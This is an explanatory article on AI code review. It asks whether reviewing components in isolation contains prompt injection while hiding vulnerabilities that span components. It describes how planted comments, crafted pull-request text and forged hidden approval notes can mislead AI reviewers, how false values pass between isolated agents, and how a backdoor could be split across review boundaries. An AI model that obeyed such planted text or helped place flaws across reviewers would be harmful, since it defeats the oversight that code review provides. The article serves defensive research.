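# Does Reviewing Code One Component at a Time Hide Vulnerabilities of the Whole Program?

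## What is isolated AI review, and which flaws appear only in the whole program?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before the change goes into use. On GitHub, a widely used site for hosting software, the author submits the change as a pull request, which contains the diff (the lines added and removed), a title and a written description. Other people can comment below it. Language models now do some of this reviewing. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry figure that one pull request in seven involved AI review by late 2025. The systems it describes range from assistants that help a human reviewer to agents that independently recommend accepting or rejecting a change.

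Such a reviewer usually receives more than the diff. Microsoft (2026) describes a common set-up in which the model also reads the title, description and comments, then posts its feedback on the pull request. GitHub's Copilot code review analyses the entire repository (all the project's files) for context and can also use issue trackers and documentation. It returns comments, suggested fixes and an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. That assessment is only advice by default, but a project can make Copilot's approval count like a teammate's. Anthropic's *Code Review* runs several agents at once, each looking for a different class of problem with the full codebase as context. It then checks their findings against the behaviour of the code and posts those that pass as comments with a severity, a file and a line. These comments neither approve nor block the change, though a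 project can write its own automation to block on them.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in the reviewed material that a language model follows as if it were an instruction. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve them for interview.

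Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the text separately from the command, so that the database never interprets the text. David C argues that a language model offers no such separation, because it receives instructions and data as one stream and only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to prioritize its operator's instructions or by marking untrusted passages, but David C doubts that either will ever prevent them completely.

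Source code can contain text planted to influence a model, for example in comments, which have no effect when the program runs but which the model still reads. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) lists possible sources of such text: a disgruntled developer, a compromised outside library on which the project depends, and a library whose code the project has copied in. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, applies the same suspicion to anything a coding agent reads. Microsoft observed injection attempts in public repositories, including one in an HTML comment, which a browser does not display but the model sees in the raw text. Copilot's reviewer takes its project-specific instructions from the branch under review. GitHub explains that this lets developers test changes to the instructions before merging them, but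 it also lets a developer who submits a change edit some of the instructions for its review.

It is less clear how well planted text works. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes scripts found on the company's network that March, which contained thousands of lines of notices in several languages telling AI reviewers that the code was harmless. Cloudflare's researchers then inserted similar notices throughout 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive, and gave the scripts to seven models. Twenty notices cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. The three strongest models' detection rates held steady or rose by a few points, and with a thousand notices, all three models flagged more of the scripts than before.

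Cloudflare also reports that average detection was 53% when the notices made up less than 1% of the file, compared with 67% when there were no notices. This comparison probably overstates the effect of the notices, because files where they make up less than 1% tend to be large, and the models did badly on large files even without notices.

Thornton found an even smaller effect. The study tested eight models on 100 vulnerable code samples, each in several versions with identical code and different comments. Comments claiming, for instance, that a security team had already audited the code changed detection rates by between −5 and +4 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. But Thornton wrote the comments once, in advance, while a real attacker can test and revise them. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that attackers who could repeatedly test and revise a pull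 request's description using a private copy of the reviewer nearly always got a known vulnerability accepted.

So crude notices mostly fail against strong models, but patient attackers do much better. A defence that still works after a reviewer has been fooled would therefore be useful, and isolation is an attempt at one.

### Dividing the review

A component is a part of a program that a reviewer handles as a unit. It can be a function (a named piece of code that other code calls), a file, a module (a group of related files) or a package (a library that programs install as a whole). Its size matters because a reviewer can see how two functions in a file fit together if assigned the whole file, but not if assigned only one of the functions. An isolated reviewer is an AI reviewer that sees only one component, plus anything the system passes to it about the others. A whole-program reviewer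 can read all the code in one working context, which is the text a model has available at one time.

The simplest arrangement is a single reviewer that reads the whole program. It can trace data from one end of the program to the other, but it also reads any planted comment in the same context as all the code it is judging.

A system can instead give each component its own isolated reviewer and accept only a verdict from it, such as "safe" or "unsafe". A combining step, which may be an ordinary program or another model, merges the verdicts into one decision. This is a form of the map-reduce pattern described in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). A planted comment now reaches only the reviewer of its own component, but no reviewer learns anything about the neighbouring code.

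Isolated reviewers can also exchange short summaries of what each component does, in place of its code. The reviewer of one component can use a summary to learn what to expect from another. A summary written by a language model can also pass on that model's mistakes, or text that an attacker got the model to repeat.

A review can use several agents without isolating them. The agents in Anthropic's service divide the work by class of problem, not by component, so a single planted comment could reach all of them.

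### Flaws that no single component contains

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read private data, run commands or crash the program. Some vulnerabilities are contained in one component, and a reviewer who sees only that component can recognise them. A cross-component flaw is a vulnerability that depends on how two or more components interact.

The nearest standard term is "interaction error". MITRE's *CWE-435*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, uses it for components that behave correctly on their own but incorrectly when combined. One of its examples is web software that developers moved from Unix to Windows. The software recognised files ending in ".jsp" as programs but treated files ending in ".JSP" as plain text by default. This was harmless on Unix, where names that differ only in capitalisation refer to different files. Windows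 treats them as the same file, so a visitor who typed ".JSP" in the address could read the program's source code.

MITRE reserves the term for products that behave according to their specifications. "Cross-component flaw" is broader because much code has no written specification, and without one, people can disagree about which component is at fault. MITRE also notes that these weaknesses appear to be under-studied. It discourages people from filing real vulnerabilities under this entry because it is too abstract, so the number filed there would be a poor measure of how common such flaws are.

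Here is a small program with three components, each of them a function:

```
A(message):  if message is longer than 250 bytes, reject it
             otherwise call B(message)

B(message):  put an 8-byte header in front of message
             call C(header + message)

C(data):     set aside a buffer of 256 bytes
             copy all of data into the buffer
```

A limits the length of incoming messages. B adds a header to each message, as networking code often does. C copies the result into a buffer, a fixed-size block of memory that is larger than any message A accepts. Each component looks reasonable alone, but a 250-byte message with an 8-byte header is 258 bytes long, and the buffer holds only 256. C writes the last two bytes past the end of the buffer, over whatever the program keeps there. This is a buffer overflow, a kind of flaw that attackers have long used to take control of programs.

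Three programmers who never compared their numbers could write this flaw by accident, or someone could write it on purpose. A backdoor is a vulnerability that someone plants deliberately. Alexopoulos and colleagues point to the one in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools, where a trusted maintainer embedded malicious code under the guise of routine maintenance. A distributed backdoor is a backdoor divided among components so that no part looks harmful alone. The code of A, B and C would be the same whether the flaw was accidental or deliberate. But an accidental flaw would cross the boundary between two reviewers' assignments only by chance, while an attacker who knows where that boundary is can put the flaw across it.

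### Misses, false alarms and soundness

A reviewer misses when it passes over a real vulnerability, and raises a false alarm when it reports one that does not exist. Judging a reviewer requires both rates. Alexopoulos and colleagues used a neutrally worded prompt to give six models 247 files with known vulnerabilities and 250 files in which developers had fixed them. GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, flagged 97% of the vulnerable files and 97% of the fixed ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, flagged 96% and 88%. Some of the flags on fixed files may have pointed to other, genuine defects. Even so, when the researchers read the reasons Opus 4.5 gave for its flags on vulnerable files, 46% were incorrect. Checking the reasons matters even more for a cross-component flaw, because a reviewer can flag component C for an irrelevant reason and appear to have found the overflow.

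Program analysis, the field that builds conventional tools for checking code, has a stricter standard. An analysis is sound for a property if it misses no violation of that property, though it may raise false alarms. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto in a computing journal, explains that the result of a sound analysis must cover every possible execution of the program. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that flags every program is sound, but such a tool is useless.

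It is hard for a tool to be sound and raise few false alarms, and provably impossible for it to be sound and raise none on every program. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever divide by zero. We could add a division by zero as the last step of any program that contains no division. The new program would divide by zero if and only if the original finishes. We could then use the checker to determine whether any such program finishes, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can do that. The same argument applies to most interesting questions about what a program does when it runs, including whether it overflows a buffer.

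Tool builders have to give something up, and they often give up soundness. *In Defense of Soundiness* observes that unsoundness is everywhere in practical whole-program tools with any claim to precision and scale. Bertrand Meyer writes in Communications of the ACM that one reason is that a tool may at first leave out difficult language features, such as a program's ability to inspect and alter itself while running. He also warns that false alarms, though harmless in theory, can be almost as bad as misses in practice. So "whole-program" describes how much code an analysis covers, not whether it is sound.

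An AI reviewer that reads the whole program is also an imperfect standard for comparison. With no planted notices, the models in Cloudflare's test caught at least 94% of the malicious scripts smaller than 500 kilobytes but only 18% of those above 3 megabytes. Part of the drop may have occurred because the researchers had to cut 47 of the scripts to fit the models' limits, which could have removed the malicious lines. But models also failed when the whole file fitted and a few harmful lines were buried in thousands of lines of ordinary library code. Isolated review could therefore miss flaws that a whole-program reviewer would catch, but it might also catch some that the whole-program reviewer overlooks in a large amount of code.

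Any way of dividing a review must be judged both by how far an injected instruction can reach and by which flaws the division hides, because either problem is easy to solve alone. Assigning an isolated reviewer to every line of code would confine a planted comment almost perfectly, but the reviewers would find almost nothing. If a single reviewer had all the code, no flaws would be hidden by division, but nothing would confine a planted comment.

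## How far does isolation limit an injected instruction?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state that once a model has read untrusted text, the system around it must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. This is the general rule behind isolation, and they describe six designs that follow it. Map-reduce and the dual-model pattern are the closest to isolated code review.

### The map-reduce and dual-model patterns

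Map-reduce is named after a method of spreading a large computation over many machines. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain it with an assistant that has to find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounting department. The system starts a separate model for each file. Each model sees only that file, has no tools that could do harm, and can only answer yes or no to whether the file contains an invoice. A combining step gathers the files that got a "yes", and another model writes and sends the email.

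If the combining step is an ordinary program, it should use operations that one false input cannot distort much. If it is a model with tools, a conventional check must first confirm that each answer has a harmless form, such as a number. Either way, a malicious file can at most be treated as an invoice, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the file's author could have achieved the same result by writing an actual invoice.

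The dual-model pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, is more general. A privileged model receives the user's instructions, plans the actions and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Suppose the user wants to send a document to an address that appears in an email. The privileged model uses the quarantined model to find the address, and the system stores the answer under a label such as VAR1. The privileged model then issues a command to send the document to VAR1, without reading what VAR1 contains. An ordinary program called the orchestrator fills in the address when it carries out the command.

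Labels let text of any length pass through the system without the privileged model reading it, but this is of limited use in code review. A quarantined reviewer could write a page about a suspected flaw, and the orchestrator could deliver it to a human, but the privileged model could not use that page to decide whether to approve the change. That decision requires an answer the model can read, so the designer still has to choose which kinds of answer are safe for it to read.

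Beurer-Kellner and colleagues claim "provable resistance to prompt injection" for agents built on their patterns. The claim covers what injected text can make the system do, and they concede that an injection can still corrupt the quarantined model's answers. In their example of a CV-screening tool, a line planted in a CV cannot reach the privileged model, but it can make the quarantined model overstate the candidate's years of experience. They also acknowledge that the constraints make agents less useful, and they advise combining several patterns because no single one is likely to cover every threat.

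It is not always obvious which formats are strict enough. For coding assistants, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the quarantined model convert outside code into a formal list of its functions, with names limited to, for example, 30 characters. In a 2025 blog post, Willison wondered whether a creative attacker could fit a harmful suggestion into a name that short. He works on the assumption that anyone who can add text to a model's input controls everything the model then outputs.

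### One hostile component among forty

Suppose a program has 40 files, each treated as a component, and one contains a vulnerability and a comment telling AI reviewers to report the code as safe. If a single reviewer reads all the files and returns 40 verdicts, the comment is in its context for every verdict and can affect them all. If 40 isolated reviewers read one file each, the comment can directly affect only one verdict.

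Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, measured how far one instruction can spread through a shared context. Some systems put several unrelated questions into one prompt to save money. Yue and Yao grouped maths and reading questions in fives and, in one question of each group, inserted an instruction to change every answer, for instance by appending a link. On average, the instruction succeeded on 63% to 97% of the answers, depending on the model. With ten questions in a prompt, the rates fell by less than five percentage points.

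The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and they were not reviewing code. One of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed fewer than 2% of the attacks once it was prompted to handle each question independently. So a planted instruction can spread to every answer in a shared context, but current models probably follow such instructions far less often than these rates suggest.

Suppose the comment in the hostile file has a 10% chance of fooling any reviewer that reads it. When it succeeds, up to 40 verdicts are wrong in the shared context, but only one is wrong under isolation. The hostile file itself has a 10% chance of passing as safe in both cases, so isolation does not make the attack less likely to succeed if the attacker's vulnerability is in that file.

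The invoice example understates the problem, because a file wrongly accepted as an invoice is only a nuisance to the accounting department. In code review, the attacker's goal is to have a vulnerable file accepted as safe.

The other 39 verdicts matter when the attacker can write to one component but would benefit from a flaw in another. A compromised library might contain a comment with an instruction to ignore a weakness in the program's login code, but the isolated reviewer of the login code never sees it. Isolation also helps when an attack requires several reviewers to err, because the attacker must then plant text in front of each of them. That is easier if all the reviewers are copies of one model, since a comment that fools one copy will often fool the others.

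Voting does not correct a wrong verdict on the hostile component. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping agent in which a quarantined model turns each customer review into two scores, and the agent looks only at the median scores. One hostile review has little influence because the others describe the same product. The 40 code-review verdicts describe different files, so 39 correct verdicts of "safe" are no evidence about the fortieth file. The sensible rule is to reject the program if any verdict is "unsafe". However, that rule also lets an attacker who wants to obstruct a project block the whole program by getting a single reviewer to return a false "unsafe" verdict.

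All of this assumes that the verdicts reach the combining step intact. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 145 million issues, pull requests, comments and project description files on GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI agents. Two thirds of what they found in issues, pull requests and comments came from projects coordinating their own agents through hidden notes. In ten projects, 47 of these notes recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a bypassed check. Anyone who can comment can write the same note. Nakibly and Babo did not examine whether the software that reads the notes checks who wrote them, and they found no attack that copied a project's real format. If a combining step collected its verdicts this way without checking the author, an attacker could forge all 40 without having to fool any of the reviewers.

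### Instructions and falsehoods

The comment directly affects one verdict, but it can indirectly affect others if the reviewers pass information to each other. That information might include an instruction that the next model follows, such as "do not check the buffer size", or a falsehood that the next model or program relies on, such as "A never passes on more than 240 bytes".

Take the program from the previous section, in which A accepts messages of up to 250 bytes, B adds an 8-byte header and C's buffer holds 256 bytes. Suppose each reviewer may pass on only a number. A's reviewer reports the length of the longest message A accepts, B's reviewer reports the length of the header, and C's reviewer adds the two. If both reports are true, the sum is 258, and C's reviewer finds the overflow.

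Suppose instead that a comment in A persuades its reviewer to report 240. The sum is now 248, which fits in the buffer, so C's reviewer declares C safe. C's reviewer has seen no injected instruction, and its arithmetic is correct. The number field had no room for an instruction, but it could still hold a false value. A yes/no field has the same weakness. If the question were whether A ever lets through more than 248 bytes, a false "no" would hide the flaw.

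Jacob and colleagues built a defence on this kind of restriction. Their quarantined model may pass on only whole numbers, decimals, true/false values and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance. They also limit how many values it can send at once, because a long enough series of numbers could encode text. In tests on shopping, scheduling meetings and fixing bugs, the restriction cut the injection success rate from 32%, 63% and 99%, respectively, to zero.

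Those zeros cover only injected instructions. Jacob and colleagues treat attempts to mislead a model with false information as a separate problem, which they concede their method does not prevent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes a similar point about separating instructions from data in general. Even when an agent follows no outside instruction, hostile data can still do harm, for example as a value the agent passes to a tool. Likewise, if a verdict of "safe" triggers an automatic merge, an attacker who obtains that verdict with false information gets the code merged without injecting an instruction.

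Free text can carry both harms. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) contrasts language models with older isolation systems, whose parts exchange messages in fixed formats. Checking a message in ordinary language requires judging its meaning, which takes another language model, and an attacker may be able to fool that model too.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows how an instruction can cross between agents that are each isolated correctly. The agents used CaMeL, a version of the dual-model pattern in which the privileged model writes a complete program of actions before the system touches any untrusted data. An orchestrating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction, which passed through the database agent and the orchestrating agent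 as data that neither privileged model read. But the orchestrating agent inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to the attacker's address.

A code review in which models write summaries for each other has the same weakness, because one reviewer's summary becomes part of the next reviewer's prompt. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending data through a separate channel that the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read. Across five models, each tested on 949 attacked tasks, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without isolation, 0.2% when each agent was isolated, and zero with the separate channel. Every attack that succeeded against the individually isolated agents had passed from one agent to another through the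 second agent's prompt. A reviewer that relies on a false summary can still reach a wrong verdict, because the separate channel does not ensure that the data is true.

Another option is to allow free text but keep it very short. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an agent that fixes bugs. One model reads the untrusted bug report and can send hints of up to 100 characters to a second model, which edits the code and never sees the report. A detector screens each hint for injections. The table compares this design with stricter ones. All the results are for GPT-5.2, but the two studies used different selections of bugs and different attacks.

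| Study | What the model that edits the code receives | Attacks that succeeded | Bugs fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and colleagues | The full bug report | 97.0% | 61.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | Nothing from the report | 0% | 0% |
| Hu and colleagues | Hints of up to 100 characters | 0% (4.7% for tailored attacks) | 62.5% |
| Jacob and colleagues | The full bug report | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| Jacob and colleagues | Numbers and fixed choices | 0% | 45.0% |

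In the tailored attacks, Hu and colleagues optimised the malicious hints in advance and planted text that made the reading model forward them. When they tested that model separately, it forwarded the hints every time. In the full test, at least one malicious hint got past the detector in 57 of 232 tasks, and the second model carried out the harmful action in 11. When they reran those 11 tasks five times each, no attack succeeded again, so the successes seem to have been partly luck. Longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs but also let more attacks through. Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and a stronger attack might succeed more often.

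These results overstate how well isolation works for code review. In both studies, only the bug report was hostile, and the model that edited the code worked from a clean copy of the project. A reviewer has no clean copy, because the code is the untrusted text. The studies also counted an attack as successful only if the agent took an action such as creating or deleting a file, whereas a reviewer does harm by accepting a false claim. A 100-character hint may be enough to locate a bug but too short to describe a component for the review of neighbouring ones, which a later section discusses.

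### Isolation compared with training and filtering

The main alternatives to isolation are training a model to resist injections, wording its prompt to resist them, and filtering its input. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve such defences, some against prompt injection and others against users trying to make a model break its rules. The original papers on most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The new study adapted its attacks to each defence, and they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Against one trained model, 2% of a benchmark's standard attacks had succeeded, compared with 96% of the adapted ones. Three of four filters let through more than 90% of the adapted attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

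Training has improved since then. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at the lowest rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 of them would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. It had some success against every model it trained against, and succeeded up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models.

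Nasr and colleagues did not test isolation, so their results do not show how well it would withstand equally determined attackers. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without isolation. Isolating each agent cut the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1, an older model, and from 1.5% to zero for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without isolation, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks adapted to the model might succeed.

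On a separate set of professional tasks, isolating each agent lowered the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Adding the separate data channel lowered those two models' share by less than one further point.

For the strongest models, then, isolation adds little measured protection against known attacks. The reason to use it is to limit attacks that nobody has written yet. Unlike any training method or filter, isolation ensures that the reviewer of one file cannot obey a comment in another file unless it receives that comment, however well the attacker words it.

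The attacks people currently attempt are cruder. Nakibly and Babo found 43 in GitHub issues and pull requests, about one in every 3.3 million items, and replayed them against five recent models. Four models never complied. The fifth, a small, fast model called GPT-5.6 Luna, complied with eight. Those eight included half of the attacks that tried to dictate the agent's conclusion, the kind most like an attack on a reviewer. The test probably understates the danger somewhat, because it gave each model one try and recorded only its first response.

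A model that resists injected instructions can also disrupt a divided review. Claude Opus 5.5 complied with none of the attacks but returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs. The step that combines the verdicts needs a rule for missing ones. An attacker who provokes a refusal can get a file through if missing verdicts count as "safe", or block the program if they count as "unsafe".

A simpler defence is to delete text that the reviewer does not need. When Nakibly and Babo removed the hidden comments, GPT-5.6 Luna stopped complying with the injected instructions altogether, although this also removes the notes that projects write for their own agents. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the text accompanying a pull request can sway AI reviewers, and that removing it restored detection in every affected case. Deletion helps protect the review of the hostile component itself, which isolation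 does not, and a system could use both. But deletion cannot remove everything an attacker might write, because function names and the messages that a program displays are part of the code the reviewer has to read.

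## How often must a reviewer look outside a piece of code to judge it?

Reviewing components in isolation hides few vulnerabilities if each component contains the evidence needed to judge it. Researchers have mostly tested this with functions, the smallest components discussed here. Their estimates of how often a reviewer must look outside the function range from 24% to 100%.

*On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that 24.3% of 769 vulnerabilities spanned more than one function. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) found that all 151 vulnerable functions examined needed outside context, while *Graph Is the Verifier* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this for 99 of 138 functions, or 72%. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that among bugs the company's developers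 fixed in 2017, over half of the fixes in some categories were for bugs that spanned more than one function.

| Study | What it counted | Sample | Who or what judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues (2024) | The fix and the failure are in different functions | 769 vulnerabilities in C and C++ | Researchers, correcting a tool | 24.3% |
| Li and colleagues (2026) | A verdict needs evidence from outside the function | 138 vulnerable functions | A language model | 71.7% |
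| Risse and colleagues | The function is vulnerable only in some contexts | 151 vulnerable functions | Two researchers | 100% |
| Facebook | The tool's explanation of the bug passes through several functions | 100 recently fixed reports | An analysis tool | Over half in some categories |

These results are compatible because the studies addressed different questions. Risse and colleagues give the example of CVE-2021-29599, an entry in a public list of known vulnerabilities. The vulnerability is in TensorFlow Lite, which runs machine-learning models on phones and other small devices. One function splits an array into equal parts, and its caller sets the number of parts. The function divides by that number without checking whether it is zero, so the program crashes if it is.

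The developers fixed this by changing the function that does the division, so under the 2024 definition the flaw does not cross functions. Risse and colleagues count it as dependent on context, because the crash could never happen if every caller already rejects zero. The 2026 question, whether the function's own code is enough for a verdict, has no obvious answer here, because the missing check is visible in the function but its importance depends on code elsewhere.

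### Where the fix and the failure lie

The 2024 study by Li and colleagues compares two places in a program: the statements that the developers changed to fix a vulnerability, and the statement where the program first goes wrong. A vulnerability is inter-procedural if these are in different functions and the second depends on the first. One of the study's examples is CVE-2015-8662, in the video and image software FFmpeg. In simplified form, the two functions look like this:

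```
ff_dwt_decode(s):   look up which decoding method s uses
                    if it is method 53, call dwt_decode53(s)

dwt_decode53(s):    width = s.linelen[s.ndeclevels - 1]
                    ...
```

Here `s` describes an image, and `ndeclevels` is the number of levels of detail to decode. The second function subtracts one from that number to get a position in a list, because list positions start at zero. If an image has zero levels, the position is −1, and the program reads memory before the start of the list. The fix makes the first function stop if the number of levels is zero.

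A reviewer who saw only `ff_dwt_decode` would find a function that picks a decoding method and passes the image along, and would have no reason to suspect that zero is a dangerous value. A reviewer who saw only `dwt_decode53` would notice the subtraction and might wonder about zero, but could not tell whether an earlier function had already excluded it. A reviewer who saw both could tell that `ff_dwt_decode` does not exclude zero.

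In 18.1% of the 769 vulnerabilities, as in this one, the function that needed the fix led to the failure by calling another function, directly or through intermediaries. In another 6.2%, the failure came after the function that needed the fix had finished. In one such Linux flaw, CVE-2018-10878, a function that checks a file system's data accepted bad values, and its caller then wrote outside the intended memory. Across both groups, the path from fix to failure involved 2.8 functions on average, so showing a reviewer one neighbouring function would often not be enough.

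The team built a tool to find the failing statements, and it was right for about 70% of the vulnerabilities. Five researchers then checked its output by hand, with at least two checking each vulnerability.

The 24.3% is probably low even by the study's own measure. A memory leak, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs, has no single statement where the failure occurs. The researchers placed the failure at the end of the function that needed the fix, so no leak could count as crossing functions. They also treated a call to a project's own memory-copying function as the failure, even if the bad read or write happened inside that function. They acknowledge that this may shorten some of the paths.

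However, when a flaw spans several functions, a reviewer who sees only the function containing the mistake may still recognise it, without knowing what harm it does later.

### Whether one function is enough for a verdict

Risse and colleagues took 300 functions that three widely used datasets label as vulnerable. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reading the functions, the fixes and any published vulnerability reports. They found that only 151 of the functions were the source of a vulnerability. Many of the others had changed only as a side effect of a fix elsewhere, for instance to pass an extra value to the repaired function.

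The researchers then checked whether each of the 151 vulnerabilities could be identified from the function alone, and none could. They agreed on 98% of these judgements before discussing the rest. Nearly half of the vulnerabilities depended on the behaviour of functions that the vulnerable function called, and about two fifths depended on the values that its callers passed in. The rest depended on type declarations (which define how data is laid out), values shared across the program, or the computer where the program runs.

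This 100% comes from a strict test, under which a function that divides by an unchecked number counts as context-dependent even if most programmers would call the missing check a bug. When a check in either the caller or the called function would have prevented the flaw, the researchers assigned the flaw to the called function, so whether that function is vulnerable always depends on its callers.

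In *SecVulEval*, Ahmed, Harzevili and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with a looser test. They checked 100 functions by hand and found relevant outside context for all but four. But they counted any outside variable, function or type connected to the vulnerable statements, and nearly every function in a real program uses at least one of these. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how often a reviewer would go wrong without that context.

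Risse and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, taking 90 functions labelled as safe and trying to invent a reasonable program in which each one would be vulnerable. They succeeded with 82. A reviewer who saw each function in isolation and flagged any that could be vulnerable in some program would catch all 151 vulnerable functions, but would also flag about 91% of the safe ones. So a reviewer needs outside context to clear safe code as much as to find flaws.

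One option is to report a conditional finding instead of a yes-or-no verdict. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) calls its function-level findings "potential" vulnerabilities because the surrounding code determines whether they are real.

### What the language model judged

In the 2026 study, Li and colleagues gave a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, the code of each function and a summary of its confirmed defect. They asked it whether a reviewer could reach a verdict from that code alone or would need evidence from outside the function. The paper does not describe any human check of the model's answers.

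Telling the model about the defect may have lowered the count, because a missing check is easier to accept as sufficient evidence once someone has confirmed that it matters. A real reviewer has no such confirmation. A model could also raise the count by asking for context that an experienced reviewer would not need, so it is hard to say how far the true figure is from 72%.

One of the paper's examples is CVE-2022-21723, in PJSIP, a library for internet calls. The function `pj_scan_get_char` reads the next character of a message without checking whether it has reached the end. The read would look ordinary to a reviewer who saw only this function. A separate type definition records where the message ends, and a caller that handles malformed messages can move the reading position past that point.

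For the 99 functions that needed outside evidence, the study also recorded where the evidence was:

| Location of the evidence | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Functions that the vulnerable function calls | 60% |
| Checks in its callers | 19% |
| Type definitions or constants | 13% |
| Earlier code that handled the same data | 8% |

This breakdown matters when deciding what to pass to an isolated reviewer. A function's code names the functions it calls, so a system can easily look them up, but the code doesn't list the function's callers, and new ones can appear later. If the evidence is mostly in called functions, supplying it is fairly easy.

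However, the breakdown is less reliable than the total. The model apparently received only the function and the defect summary, so it had to infer what was in code it had not read. Risse and colleagues, who could look at the whole project, found that about two fifths of their cases depended on values from callers. That is well above 19%, and also above the 27% reached by adding the earlier code that handled the data. The two samples came from different datasets, which could explain some of the gap.

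### Bugs that developers chose to fix

Facebook's analysis tool, Infer, attaches a trace to each report, a list of the steps through the code that lead to the bug. Facebook engineers took 100 recent reports that developers had fixed and sorted them by whether the trace stayed within one function, stayed within one file or went through several files. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that traces crossed functions in over half of the fixes in each of three categories: null dereferences (using a reference that points to nothing), data races and security issues.

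A data race occurs when two parts of a program use the same data at the same time and at least one of them changes it. Facebook counted a race between two functions as staying within one function if each function contained its own access to the data. Someone reviewing either function alone would have seen only half of that race, so Facebook's count of bugs that span functions is too low as a measure of what isolated review would miss.

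The count also depends on what Infer can find. Facebook built it partly to detect bugs that cross functions, so such bugs are likely to be overrepresented among its reports. The engineers had added many checks for Objective-C that look at one function at a time, and a larger share of the null dereferences in Objective-C code stayed within one function.

Even with access to the whole program, reviewers can't always tell whether a bug is real. Infer reported a possible null dereference in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, with a trace that ran through eight functions and six files. An OpenSSL developer fixed it, but Facebook's engineers spent hours on the report and still couldn't tell whether the bug could occur.

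### Known vulnerabilities are a selected sample

All four counts cover only flaws that somebody found and fixed. If flaws that cross components are harder to find, they are more common in real code than in these samples. Facebook's sample contains only flaws reported by Infer, an automated tool. The other three consist largely of C and C++ code, where memory errors dominate. The 2024 study covers only ten kinds of flaw, none of which involves access control.

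The 2026 sample went through another filter because it comes from PrimeVul, a dataset whose builders tried to leave out fixes that change several functions, as *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) points out. The filter may make the 72% too low by removing flaws that cross functions, but the size of this effect is unclear because PrimeVul may still contain many such flaws. The 2024 study by Li and colleagues tested the shortcut of treating a vulnerability as inter-procedural whenever its fix changed more than one function, and found that it missed 91% of the vulnerabilities that really were inter-procedural. The FFmpeg flaw, for example, involves two functions, but its fix changed only one.

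None of these figures estimates how often a distributed backdoor would cross a boundary, because the flaws in these samples are overwhelmingly accidents.

### From functions to larger components

The two FFmpeg functions are in the same file, so a reviewer given the whole file could compare them. Risse and colleagues expect that dependence on context "may be much less pronounced" for files and modules, but they leave this to further study.

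Sijwali, Lakshmanan and colleagues (2026) provide the best file-level figures in *RootSink*. They reproduced 1,954 crashes in C and C++ programs, most of them found by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to see what breaks. In 50% of the crashes, the developers' fix did not change the file where the program crashed.

One of the crashes, also in PJSIP, closely resembles the program with functions A, B and C from the first section. A function checks that a piece of a network message fits in the space that remains, but does not count a 4-byte header. Three calls deeper, another function copies the piece and reads past the end of the buffer.

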